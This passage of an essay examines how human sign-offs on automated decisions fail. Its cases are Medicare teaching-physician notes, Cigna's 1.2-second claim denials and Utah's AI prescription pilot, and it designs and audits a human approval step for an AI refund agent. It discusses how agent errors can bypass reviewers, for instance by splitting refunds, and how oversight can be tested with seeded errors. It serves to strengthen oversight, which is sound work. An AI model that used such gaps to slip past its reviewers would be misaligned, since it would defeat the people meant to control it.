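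The standard had also been unclear. Medicare pays private contractors to process its claims, and until 1993 Dartmouth's contractor accepted countersignatures as evidence that the attending was present. A 1994 internal memo at the Medicare agency called its instructions on physical presence "admittedly ambiguous". But clear feedback didn't reliably fix the problem. Jefferson's contractor reported noncompliance rates of 15% in 1981, 45% in 1986 and 69% in 1988. Stricter reviewers or a different mix of services could explain some of the rise, but the rates don't suggest that repeated audits had made the attendings careful.

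*Pitt pays $17 million to settle PATH suit* (1998) reports that the University of Pittsburgh said its settlement had "nothing to do with the quality of services provided to patients". The university had an interest in saying so, but the audits GAO describes don't contradict it, because they examined billing and did not count the mistakes that attendings caught or missed.

### What a note can prove

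An attending who writes the approved sentence in the notes of patients they never saw passes an audit unless another record contradicts it, while one who examines every patient but writes nothing fails. Even an honest note shows only that the attending was present, and they can still overlook the same swollen leg as the resident.

Some of the sample notes in the 2011 manual are much better evidence. In one, the attending agrees with the resident except that the patient's heart murmur is louder, and orders an ultrasound of the heart. In another, the patient's legs have become weaker and the attending orders an MRI scan. Details that aren't in the resident's note strongly suggest that the attending examined the patient. CMS accepted such notes but didn't require them, which was probably wise, because some patients are exactly as the resident described, and a doctor who had to add something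 to every note would add trivia.

CMS has since relaxed its documentation rules. In 2011, a resident's note that the attending was present did not suffice. CMS's *Documentation of Evaluation and Management Services of Teaching Physicians* (2019) allows a resident's or nurse's note to show the attending's presence, and drops the list of refused phrases. A nurse may be a better witness to that presence than the attending, who gets the fee. A resident is a weaker witness because they have to vouch for their own supervisor.

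Template text is a bigger problem. Electronic records let doctors insert a "macro", which *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from the Medicare contractor Palmetto GBA, defines as a command that generates predetermined text the user doesn't edit. An attending can use a macro as their required personal statement if they insert it themselves in a password-protected system. CMS's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2024) states that the documentation is insufficient if the resident and the attending both use only macros. But if the resident writes something specific about the patient, the attending's entire contribution can be a stored sentence saying that they saw the patient and agree.

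The attending physician can still be penalized if the stored sentence is false. But the sentence reads the same whether the physician examined the patient carefully, glanced in from the doorway or never visited. Doctors' notes had been becoming formulaic even without macros. AAPC, an association of medical coders, reported that after an earlier relaxation of the rules in 2002, coders complained that notes were shrinking towards the "rubber-stamp" phrases that Medicare refused.

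### Cigna's bulk denials

The time a reviewer spends on an item is harder to fake with a template. If it is short enough, it can prove that the reviewer didn't check the item, but no length of time can prove that they did.

Insurance laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were rejecting claims with almost no review. An algorithm called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of accepted conditions for each test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds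 to do 50 at a time."

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, the work would have occupied about 75 doctors full time for the same two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

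Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. However, Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He thought the system cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

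Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the documents are accurate, the sign-off was not a check. The documents don't show how many of the denials were wrong, and the number of appeals wouldn't either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Cigna wrongly refused at least one claim, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a man's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man's records showed no earlier deficiency, and Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer found the test justified, seven months after he had it.

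The economics resemble the case in Lijo's search model where the reviewer loses little from a mistake. A wrong denial cost the patient a few hundred dollars and the doctor apparently nothing, while the scorecard tracked how many cases the doctor handled. Former executives said that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the claims were worth, and Cigna had previously just paid many of them. A full review may have been a waste of money, but Cigna still had no good reason to put a doctor's signature on a decision the doctor hadn't made. It could have paid the claims or asked regulators to let software deny them openly.

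It is undecided whether any of this broke the law. In a proposed class action filed in California in July 2023, patients allege that Cigna used PxDx to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). The complaint also cites the 1.2-second average, according to The Hospitalist, but this appears to be ProPublica's figure rather than a second measurement.

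At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty survived, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was needed. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, so Drozd did not rule on whether the reviews were a sham. The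 two sides were still collecting evidence in August 2026, and Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides had also agreed to share witness interviews with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

### How other laws define human involvement

California's insurance regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim but leave courts to decide how much reading is thorough. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who was "truly rubber-stamping" software output would struggle to meet that state's standard, which requires the doctor to be objective and flexible in each case. SB 1120, a California statute passed in 2024, is more specific. It allows only a qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and it requires them to consider the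 patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, so they must look at the underlying patient information. If a court accepted the former employees' account that doctors signed PxDx denials in bulk without opening the files, that practice would clearly fail this requirement.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an employer can't avoid this rule by having someone routinely click "approve" without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

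In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part in the decisions, whereas the Cigna case produced no finding.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, but names none of the four conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the people overseeing a high-risk AI system to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias. The article sets no minimum time per item and no maximum caseload.

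The test in the 2018 guidelines, whether the reviewer influences the result, comes closest to measuring whether the review has an effect. But a reviewer who rejects outputs at random has plenty of influence, nearly all of it harmful, and even a careful reviewer would have none if the system happened to make no mistakes. None of these provisions requires an organisation to show what share of errors its reviewers stop. Until one does, a company can comply by giving a competent person the file and the power to reject the output, even if that person never notices an error.

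### Who should answer for a wrong approval

Some people expect liability to make reviewers careful. The search model supports this up to a point, because a reviewer who bears more of the consequences of a missed error has more reason to keep checking. Liability also gives reviewers a reason to refuse to sign. If Cigna's doctors had expected to be held personally responsible for each denial, some would presumably have asked for the files or stopped signing.

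Liability works only if the reviewer is able to check. In the model, a reviewer who already uses all of a two-minute limit catches no more errors when the penalty rises tenfold, and no penalty helps if the raw data is missing. Liability is then worse than useless, because the reviewer can be blamed and the organisation that set the time limit can cite the signature in its defence. A doctor who has to check an AI scribe's note from memory is in roughly this position.

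The best answer to this objection is that reviewers who can't check an output can refuse to sign until they have the time and data to check it, like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model who demands evidence before approving. That is reasonable advice for someone supervising their own AI agent, but less helpful for an employee with a monthly scorecard, whose employer can find somebody else to sign. Frightened reviewers may also withhold approval too often.

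I think the organisation should bear most of the liability, because it decides how many items each reviewer gets and what they can see.

In the hospital settlements of the 1990s, the institutions and their physician groups paid, not individual attendings. But they were liable for bills without proper documentation, so they had reason to improve their documentation. When the University of Pennsylvania became worried about its billing in 1992, it introduced new billing instructions, training and internal reviews. Liability for missed errors would instead give an organisation a reason to catch those errors.

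If only the organisation is liable, though, a reviewer with enough time and the right data may still not bother to check the output. The experiments with clinicians and AI advice didn't vary accountability, so they can't show how much personal liability would help. A fair division would hold reviewers responsible for errors that a careful person would have caught under the same conditions, and the organisation for the rest. To apply it, a court would need evidence of what careful people catch in two minutes with the same screen, which neither a signature nor a stored sentence provides.

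## Designing an approval step for an AI agent

Whoever sets up an approval step decides how much time reviewers get, what they can see and what happens when they refuse. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle complaints. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order and proposes a refund, and one employee must approve every refund before the shop pays it. The agent proposes 400 refunds a day, of which 24 are wrong. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the reviewer has 1.2 minutes for each refund and has to open the order record in a separate program.

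### Deciding which refunds need a person

The shop can sort refunds by how much harm a wrong one would do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Type of refund | Number a day | Wrong | Average size of a wrong one | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than the customer paid, or already refunded | 10 | 10 | $100 | Software refuses |
| Under $50, to the original card, and delivery records support the claim | 330 | 4 | $20 | Software pays |
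| All others | 60 | 10 | $300 | The reviewer |

A five-minute check by a reviewer who earns $30 an hour costs $2.50. Errors cost the shop an average of 24 cents per small refund, so checking each one would waste money. In the last group, errors cost an average of $50 per refund.

The shop can also make automatic refunds easier to undo by holding them overnight before paying, so anyone who spots a problem can still cancel them.

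The sorting software has to read the delivery company's records directly. If it relies on the agent's statement that a parcel is lost, the agent's mistakes can bypass the reviewer. The software also needs a limit per customer, or the agent could split a $200 refund into five of $40. The reviewer sees only the refunds the agent proposes, so customers the agent wrongly turns down need a way to reach a person.

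Software can judge better than people even when no simple rule applies. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while testers blocked 14%. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype at the self-driving company Nuro that automatically approved about 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Some engineers who use Anthropic's classifier still personally review messages to other people and changes to live systems. The article is Anthropic's own account of satisfied customers and doesn't report what share of dangerous actions was caught.

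*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, is weak evidence against checking only the riskiest items. Of the 35 units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation, 24 reported five or more medication errors a year, compared with eight of the 30 that double-checked every drug and nine of the 24 that double-checked nothing. Checking dangerous drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the difference probably has another cause. Units may have introduced the targeted checks after a run of errors, or units that use them may be better at noticing and reporting errors.

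### Approving a plan, one refund or a whole batch

The shop needs approvals at more than one level. The agent might propose a policy, such as refunding the delivery fee whenever a parcel is ten days late. A manager should approve that policy, because one mistake in it would affect hundreds of customers. But the agent may misapply even a sound policy, so the reviewer still has to approve the 60 riskier refunds one at a time.

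The 330 automatic refunds can go to the reviewer as a single list before the overnight payment, grouped by product and reason. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review. Forty refunds for the same kettle would stand out in the list, even if each looks ordinary by itself. The shop shouldn't record this as 330 individual checks. Cigna's doctors allegedly signed denials in batches without opening the files, and a reviewer who only skims the list would likewise be approving refunds without examining each customer's case.

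### What to show the reviewer

For each of the 60 refunds, the screen should show the exact amount, the account that will receive it, the customer's own message and photographs, the order record and any earlier refunds. Suppose a customer writes that two of six glasses arrived broken, but the agent summarises this as "glasses arrived broken" and proposes refunding all six. A reviewer who reads only the summary has no reason to object.

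The Nottingham radiology study supports this choice, since most of the serious errors there were findings missing from the resident's report. Putting everything on one screen also saves the reviewer from searching. But raw data can be false too, since the customer's photograph could be fake.

Drawing attention to the right part of the data may or may not help. Visual explanations helped radiologists resist wrong advice in the Milan mammography study. In the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), highlighting passages did not notably change how often people accepted wrong AI suggestions. The shop should at least avoid showing a green tick beside "claim verified" if the agent did the verifying, because a similar display made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

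### Asking the reviewer to judge first

Designers can use cognitive forcing functions to make people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of these. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

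| When the AI was wrong | Immediate suggestion | Forcing function | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the catch rate, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The forcing functions also didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with them and 56% without. These figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, so people also rejected more good advice. They rated the forcing functions as more complex but no more mentally demanding. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to prefer judging first to a simple delay.

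Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced ten-second pause after the AI's advice reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. The pause was used only when people's trust was high. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

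People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, but the difference was statistically significant only compared with the "what if" group, not with people who had no questions to answer. Examining assumptions and answering "what if" questions together was no better. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful, so the shop shouldn't choose a prompt by asking reviewers which one they like.

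*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians made diagnoses, either seeing the AI's opinion first or giving their own first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, which was also not a significant difference. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so the trial mostly tested whether clinicians accepted good advice and can't show how often they would have caught bad advice.

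Everett and colleagues also noticed that when the AI could see the clinician's answer, its supposedly independent analysis seemed to shift towards that answer. If the shop asks its reviewer to judge first, it should therefore hide the reviewer's judgement from the agent.

The time a forcing function takes depends heavily on the number of items. A 30-second wait on all 400 refunds would use 200 minutes and leave 42 seconds to check each one. On 60 refunds, it would use half an hour. The shop could have the reviewer enter the amount they would refund before the agent's figure appears. It could then keep both figures and require a reason if the reviewer switches to the agent's. Refunds suit this because the answer is a single number. Since the evidence is mixed, the shop should try it on half of the 60 refunds before making it permanent.

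### Limiting the caseload

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for people who supervise agents, but they don't test how much these measures help. Anthropic's testers seemed to get less careful as a session went on, but no study here establishes how many refunds someone can review before getting careless.

The shop has to pick a limit anyway. Suppose it allows five hours of reviewing a day, in blocks of about an hour. The reviewer then has five minutes for each of the 60 refunds. Between blocks, they answer customers and handle some refunds without the agent, which maintains the skill they need to judge its work.

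With a limit in place, the shop also needs a plan for busy days. If a storm delays deliveries and 150 refunds need review, reviewing them at five minutes each will take 12.5 hours. The shop can train a second reviewer or let customers wait until the next day. If it pays all unreviewed refunds at midnight, the reviewer becomes a "switch" in Baum and Laux's terms, because refunds go out unless someone objects in time.

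### Choosing the reviewer

Skill helps reviewers catch errors, but perhaps less than employers hope. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online crowd workers 75.5%. The shop still needs a reviewer who knows its products and refund rules, because anyone else can only guess whether a claim is reasonable.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. A refusal should stand unless a named manager overturns it and records why, and refusing should take no more clicks than approving.

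Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from approval. An employee who earns a bonus for closing complaints quickly gains by approving, and one who earns a bonus for saving money gains by refusing valid claims, so the shop should not reward its reviewer for either. This separation is much harder when people supervise their own coding agents, so automatic limits on what the agent can do matter more there.

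Threatening reviewers with consequences may not make them better reviewers. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often, though this was a trend rather than a firm result.

### Adding a second reviewer

Hospitals have long used double-checks to prevent medication errors. Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

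Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses complied more than 90% of the time, but only 36 of the checks (1.0% of those doses) were independent. In 3,296 cases, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check. For the doses that required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did one, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher.

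Optional checks looked better. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and these had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses may have asked for help when they had a doubt, so the second nurse looked properly. Or the nurses who ask for checks may be more careful.

The study shows that a rule requiring two people can produce thousands of completed checks, very few of them independent. It found only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works.

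Other research doesn't settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them randomised. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites that review as finding insufficient evidence that double-checking beats single-checking, although its own data linked double-checks to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. Even in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation designed to test drug safety, staff completed a median of just one of the seven items in a double-check.

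Each double-check in Westbrook's study took 6.4 minutes. At that rate, double-checking all 60 refunds would take 6.4 hours, more than the first reviewer's whole allowance. The shop could reserve a second reviewer for refunds above $500. If there are five a day, double-checking them would take about half an hour.

The second reviewer should enter an amount without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the agent's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers of mammograms had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person, which is a further reason to hide the first reviewer's decision in particular.

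### The refund step before and after

The table combines the changes for the first reviewer. The catch rates come from the formula in Lijo's search model, with an assumed average of five minutes to find an error, or 2.5 minutes when the raw data is on one screen. The money column includes the $80 a day lost on small automatic refunds.

| Design | Refunds reviewed | Minutes for each | Catch rate on reviewed refunds | Money wrongly refunded a day |
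|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 1.2 | 21% | $3,210 |
| With sorting | 60 | 8 | 80% | $690 |
| With sorting and a five-hour limit | 60 | 5 | 63% | $1,180 |
| With sorting, the limit and raw data on one screen | 60 | 5 | 86% | $490 |

Sorting saves the most. The five-hour limit appears harmful only because the formula omits fatigue, and the shop gets three hours of other work in return. These results are best cases because they assume the reviewer uses all the available time, so the shop also has to measure what its reviewer catches.

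### Releasing work step by step

The shop can't know on the first day that only four of the 330 small refunds will be wrong. It could start the agent on 60 refunds a day while employees handle the rest as before, then release one type of refund at a time.

Medical training already grants independence task by task, based on the trainee's record with each one. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, introduced the idea of "entrustable professional activities", tasks that a supervisor hands over once the trainee has shown they can do them. A resident might admit routine patients alone at night but still need supervision to insert a chest drain.

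Suppose the reviewer checks 300 small refunds and finds four wrong. Allowing for chance, the true error rate is probably below about 3%. At $20 per error, mistakes would cost at most 61 cents per refund, well under the $2.50 a check costs. Even if the reviewer missed half of the errors, the cost would be about $1.20. The shop can then release small refunds without review and keep reviewing the rest.

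### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying a medical version of this with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the AI renew drugs on a fixed list for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. The AI can't start or change a treatment or renew controlled substances. A physician must review the first 250 patients' prescriptions before they go to the pharmacy, and the AI must refer unclear cases to a physician. Doctronic reports every month how often physicians agreed with the AI's approvals and refusals.

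The agreement lasts 12 months, and either the state office or Doctronic can end it at any time. Drug Topics (2026) reports that the parties signed it in late 2025, so its first term ends around the end of 2026.

After about three months of use, every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation, according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases where clinicians disagreed with the AI as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to exploit the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

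On 20 April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). By October, Utah had added pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

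If physicians reviewed 250 patients and found no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they caught only half of the dangerous renewals, it could be as high as 2.4%. Agreement rates don't reveal the ones they missed, because a physician who follows the AI's wrong decision also counts as agreeing.

Doctronic's proposal cites a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. The study didn't test prescription renewals, so a supervisor who grants trust task by task would give it little weight, just as a resident's skill with sprained ankles is weak evidence of how well they manage blood pressure drugs.

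Another question is what raw data the reviewer should see. The patient photographs the old label or bottle, Doctronic looks up the latest prescription in an outside database, and the AI asks about side effects, other drugs, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, a physician who sees only those answers will miss it too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and compares this with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

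### Why an AI's record is weaker evidence

An agent's developer can replace the underlying model overnight, and the new version may fail on cases the old one handled correctly. The shop's record of 300 refunds would then come from a system the shop no longer uses, whereas a resident who has managed 300 admissions well will be much the same doctor next month.

An AI's mistakes also spread further. A resident who misunderstands a drug's dose endangers their own patients, while every copy of an AI may make the same mistake at once. If the shop's agent misreads a new returns policy, it could get all 330 small refunds wrong in one day. The 300 refunds may also leave out some kinds of refund. If no customer paid with a gift card that week, even a perfect record gives no information about gift cards.

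Supervisors also know how trainees tend to go wrong, partly because they were once trainees. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) explains that language models can be unreliable in different ways from people. The models invent answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their confidence and respond differently to small changes in wording. An attending who sees a resident handle a hard case well can reasonably expect them to manage an easier one. The shop can't assume this about an agent, which might settle a complicated claim correctly and then get a simple one wrong because the customer phrased it unusually.

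An AI's record is easier to renew than a medical resident's in one respect. Before using a new version, the shop can run 1,000 settled refund cases through it and examine every changed answer, while a hospital can't have a resident repeat last year's admissions. But old cases won't include next month's products or policies, and some of the settled answers may be wrong.

The shop should therefore be ready to bring back human review after relaxing it. After a model update or refund policy change, it could send small refunds back to the reviewer until another 300 have gone through. At 60 a day, that would take five days if employees handled the other refunds themselves. The shop could also stop all automatic payments whenever the day's total passes $10,000, since 330 refunds averaging $20 come to only $6,600.

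## Auditing whether reviewers catch errors

The online shop's 86% catch rate comes from a formula, and its reviewer may catch far fewer wrong refunds. The shop can check this by planting known errors, having someone re-review refunds the reviewer approved, and studying the software's logs.

### Planting errors

A seeded error is a known error that an auditor places among real items. The share of seeds that the reviewer stops directly measures the catch rate. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers worked this way. If the shop adds two seeds a day to the 60 refunds its reviewer already handles, it will have 50 seeds after 25 working days, and the reviewer will spend an extra ten minutes a day.

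The best seeds copy real mistakes. For example, an auditor could take a correct refund for two broken glasses and raise it to cover all six, without changing the customer's message or photographs. Someone who knows the refund rules should try each seed first to check that the evidence reveals the error. Another colleague should then try to pick out the seeds from among real refunds, because if they can, the reviewer can too. The mix of errors also matters because some are much harder to catch than others, as in the hidden-defect experiment. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of test items that represent what staff need to find.

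Software should choose each seed's position at random. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, expected tests at varying intervals to work much better than tests at fixed ones. A reviewer who knows when seeds will arrive can be careful only at those times. The software can still split the seeds evenly between the first and last 30 minutes of an hour's reviewing, and randomise their positions within each half hour.

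A seeded refund must never reach the bank. Each one can carry a marker, hidden from the reviewer, that makes the payment software block it. The shop should test this with a one-cent refund to its own account before the audit starts. For a coding agent, the software can display a dangerous command and run nothing even if the user approves it. People who supervise their own agents can't surprise themselves with seeded commands, so the tool's maker would have to build them in.

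Reviewers should know that they are tested and what their employer does with the results, but not which items are tests. Mitchell and colleagues, who suggest planting errors in agents' output, warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge their performance.

### What 50 seeds can show

If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 74% and 85%. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90%, the shop would need about 200 seeded errors before the change and another 200 after it.

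Comparing individual reviewers also takes many seeds. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 airport screeners. They needed about 100 seeds per person for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By their formula, 50 seeds would give about 0.54. They advise at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 seeds on average. The shop's 50 seeds can show whether its approval step works, but they are a poor basis for punishing individual reviewers.

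### Re-reviewing approved items

Seeds show how well the reviewer catches errors the auditor thought of. Blind re-review can find errors the auditor didn't think of. Suppose the reviewer's decisions on 1,500 real refunds over the 25 days were as follows, although the shop doesn't know it yet.

| | Wrong refunds | Correct refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 200 | 50 |
| Approved | 50 | 1,200 |

The shop randomly picks 200 of the 1,250 approved refunds and mixes in 100 of the 250 refusals so that the second reviewer can't guess the first verdict. It hides the first reviewer's decision and gives the second reviewer the raw data and more time. A third person settles disagreements without knowing who decided what.

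If the second reviewer makes no mistakes, they should find about eight wrong refunds among the 200 approvals, or 4%. Since the first reviewer approved 1,250 of 1,500 refunds, the escape rate is 4% × 1,250/1,500, or 3.3%, with a 95% interval from 1.7% to 6.4%. The second reviewer should also find about 20 correct refunds among the 100 refusals, which implies about 50 false rejections in all, or 4% of the 1,250 correct refunds.

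These figures also put the catch rate for real errors at 200/250, or 80%, the same as for the seeds. If the second reviewer had found 20 wrong refunds among the 200 approvals instead of eight, about 125 would have escaped in total and the catch rate would have been 62%, which would mean the seeds were easier to catch than the real errors.

The second reviewer will miss some errors too. If they found 55% of the errors that the first had missed, as in the breast MRI study, the true escape rate would be about 6%, not 3.3%. The shop can check by slipping the ten seeds that the first reviewer missed into the second reviewer's pile, though ten seeds give only a rough estimate.

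What if the second reviewer finds no errors? If a share p of approved refunds is wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3/k

If a sample of 100 refunds contains no errors, the overall error rate is probably below 3%. Lijo uses the same reasoning to work out when a worker can safely stop checking an AI's drafts. Showing that the error rate is below his threshold of 0.85% takes 352 drafts with no errors.

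One error among the 352 would raise the limit to about 1.35%, and the shop would need about 560 items in total, with no second error, to bring it back under 0.85%. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold, has only a 24% chance of producing 352 clean items in a row. A single error therefore doesn't prove that the system is too unreliable.

### What logs add

Software can log every refund at almost no cost, recording how long it stayed open, which evidence the reviewer looked at, and, if they refused it, why. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers who disagree with the agent less as they tire, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These patterns can all have innocent explanations, such as a reviewer getting faster with practice or the agent improving.

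As with Cigna's denials, very short review times can show that nobody checked, but longer times are weaker evidence that somebody did. A one-minute minimum makes review times even less informative, because a reviewer can open a refund request, answer a message, and approve the refund when the minute is up.

Logs are most useful for explaining why a reviewer missed a seed. Suppose the reviewer enlarged the customer's photographs for 36 of the 40 seeds they caught, but for only three of the ten they missed. Showing the photographs at full size might help more than allowing another minute. The reviewer's stated reasons for refusals may also show which seeds they stopped by luck. A reviewer who refuses 4% of correct refunds would stop about two of the 50 seeds that way.

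### Reading the two rates together

A reviewer's catch rate can fall because they have become worse at telling right from wrong, or because they have become more reluctant to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. It converts each rate into a z-score, its position on a bell curve measured in standard deviations, and subtracts one from the other:

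discrimination = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers, first half hour | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Ann, second half hour | 50% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| Ben, second half hour | 50% | 5% | 1.6 |

Ann can still tell wrong refunds from correct ones but wants more evidence before she refuses. Reminding her how common errors are may help. Ben has become worse at telling them apart and may need a break, more time or clearer data. A report that gave only the catch rate would not show this difference.

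The shop should also break both rates down by position in the session, because an overall score of 40 out of 50 could combine 24 catches out of 25 in the first half hour with 16 out of 25 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100, but it could easily produce a split of 22 and 18.

Nobody knows how soon a refund reviewer's attention drops. The EU limits airport X-ray screeners to 20 minutes at a time, but even for them, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* states that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes one study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

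### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms and road hazards. Real targets can be even rarer, as in North American breast screening, where three or four women per 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

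*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change detectably. They behaved like Ann in the table above. The true shift may be smaller, because the larger studies found smaller shifts. Most of this research also involves looking for something in a picture, so the effect could differ for people reading refunds or commands.

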